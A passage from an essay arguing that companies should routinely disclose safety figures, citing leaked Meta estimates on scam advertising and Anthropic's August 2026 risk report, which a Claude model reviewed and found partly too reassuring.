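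Critics also argue that without routine disclosure the public learns only from leaks, which companies can dismiss as selective. Davy cites an estimate in internal Meta documents that 10% of the company's advertising revenue came from scammers. Meta replied that the documents gave a selective and distorted view. It may have been right, but outsiders couldn't tell because Meta had published no comparable figure.

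None of the companies' reasons justifies withholding everything. Attackers gain little from learning that a filter's precision is 60%, or that testers spent 1,700 hours on it. Companies can show a list of unmonitored systems only to an auditor. Privacy is a reason to restrict who reads conversations, but it hardly applies to counts.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how hard it is for a company to judge its own redactions. Before publishing it, Anthropic had a Claude model spend 24 minutes reviewing the draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web, the model called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but found one section more reassuring than the full record supported. It objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave, when the company could have published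 a less detailed version.

Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, which few companies would have done. But the reviewer was Anthropic's own model, a fact noted in the model's output, and the incident stayed redacted. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, can demand an outside audit of these reports but had not done so as of August.
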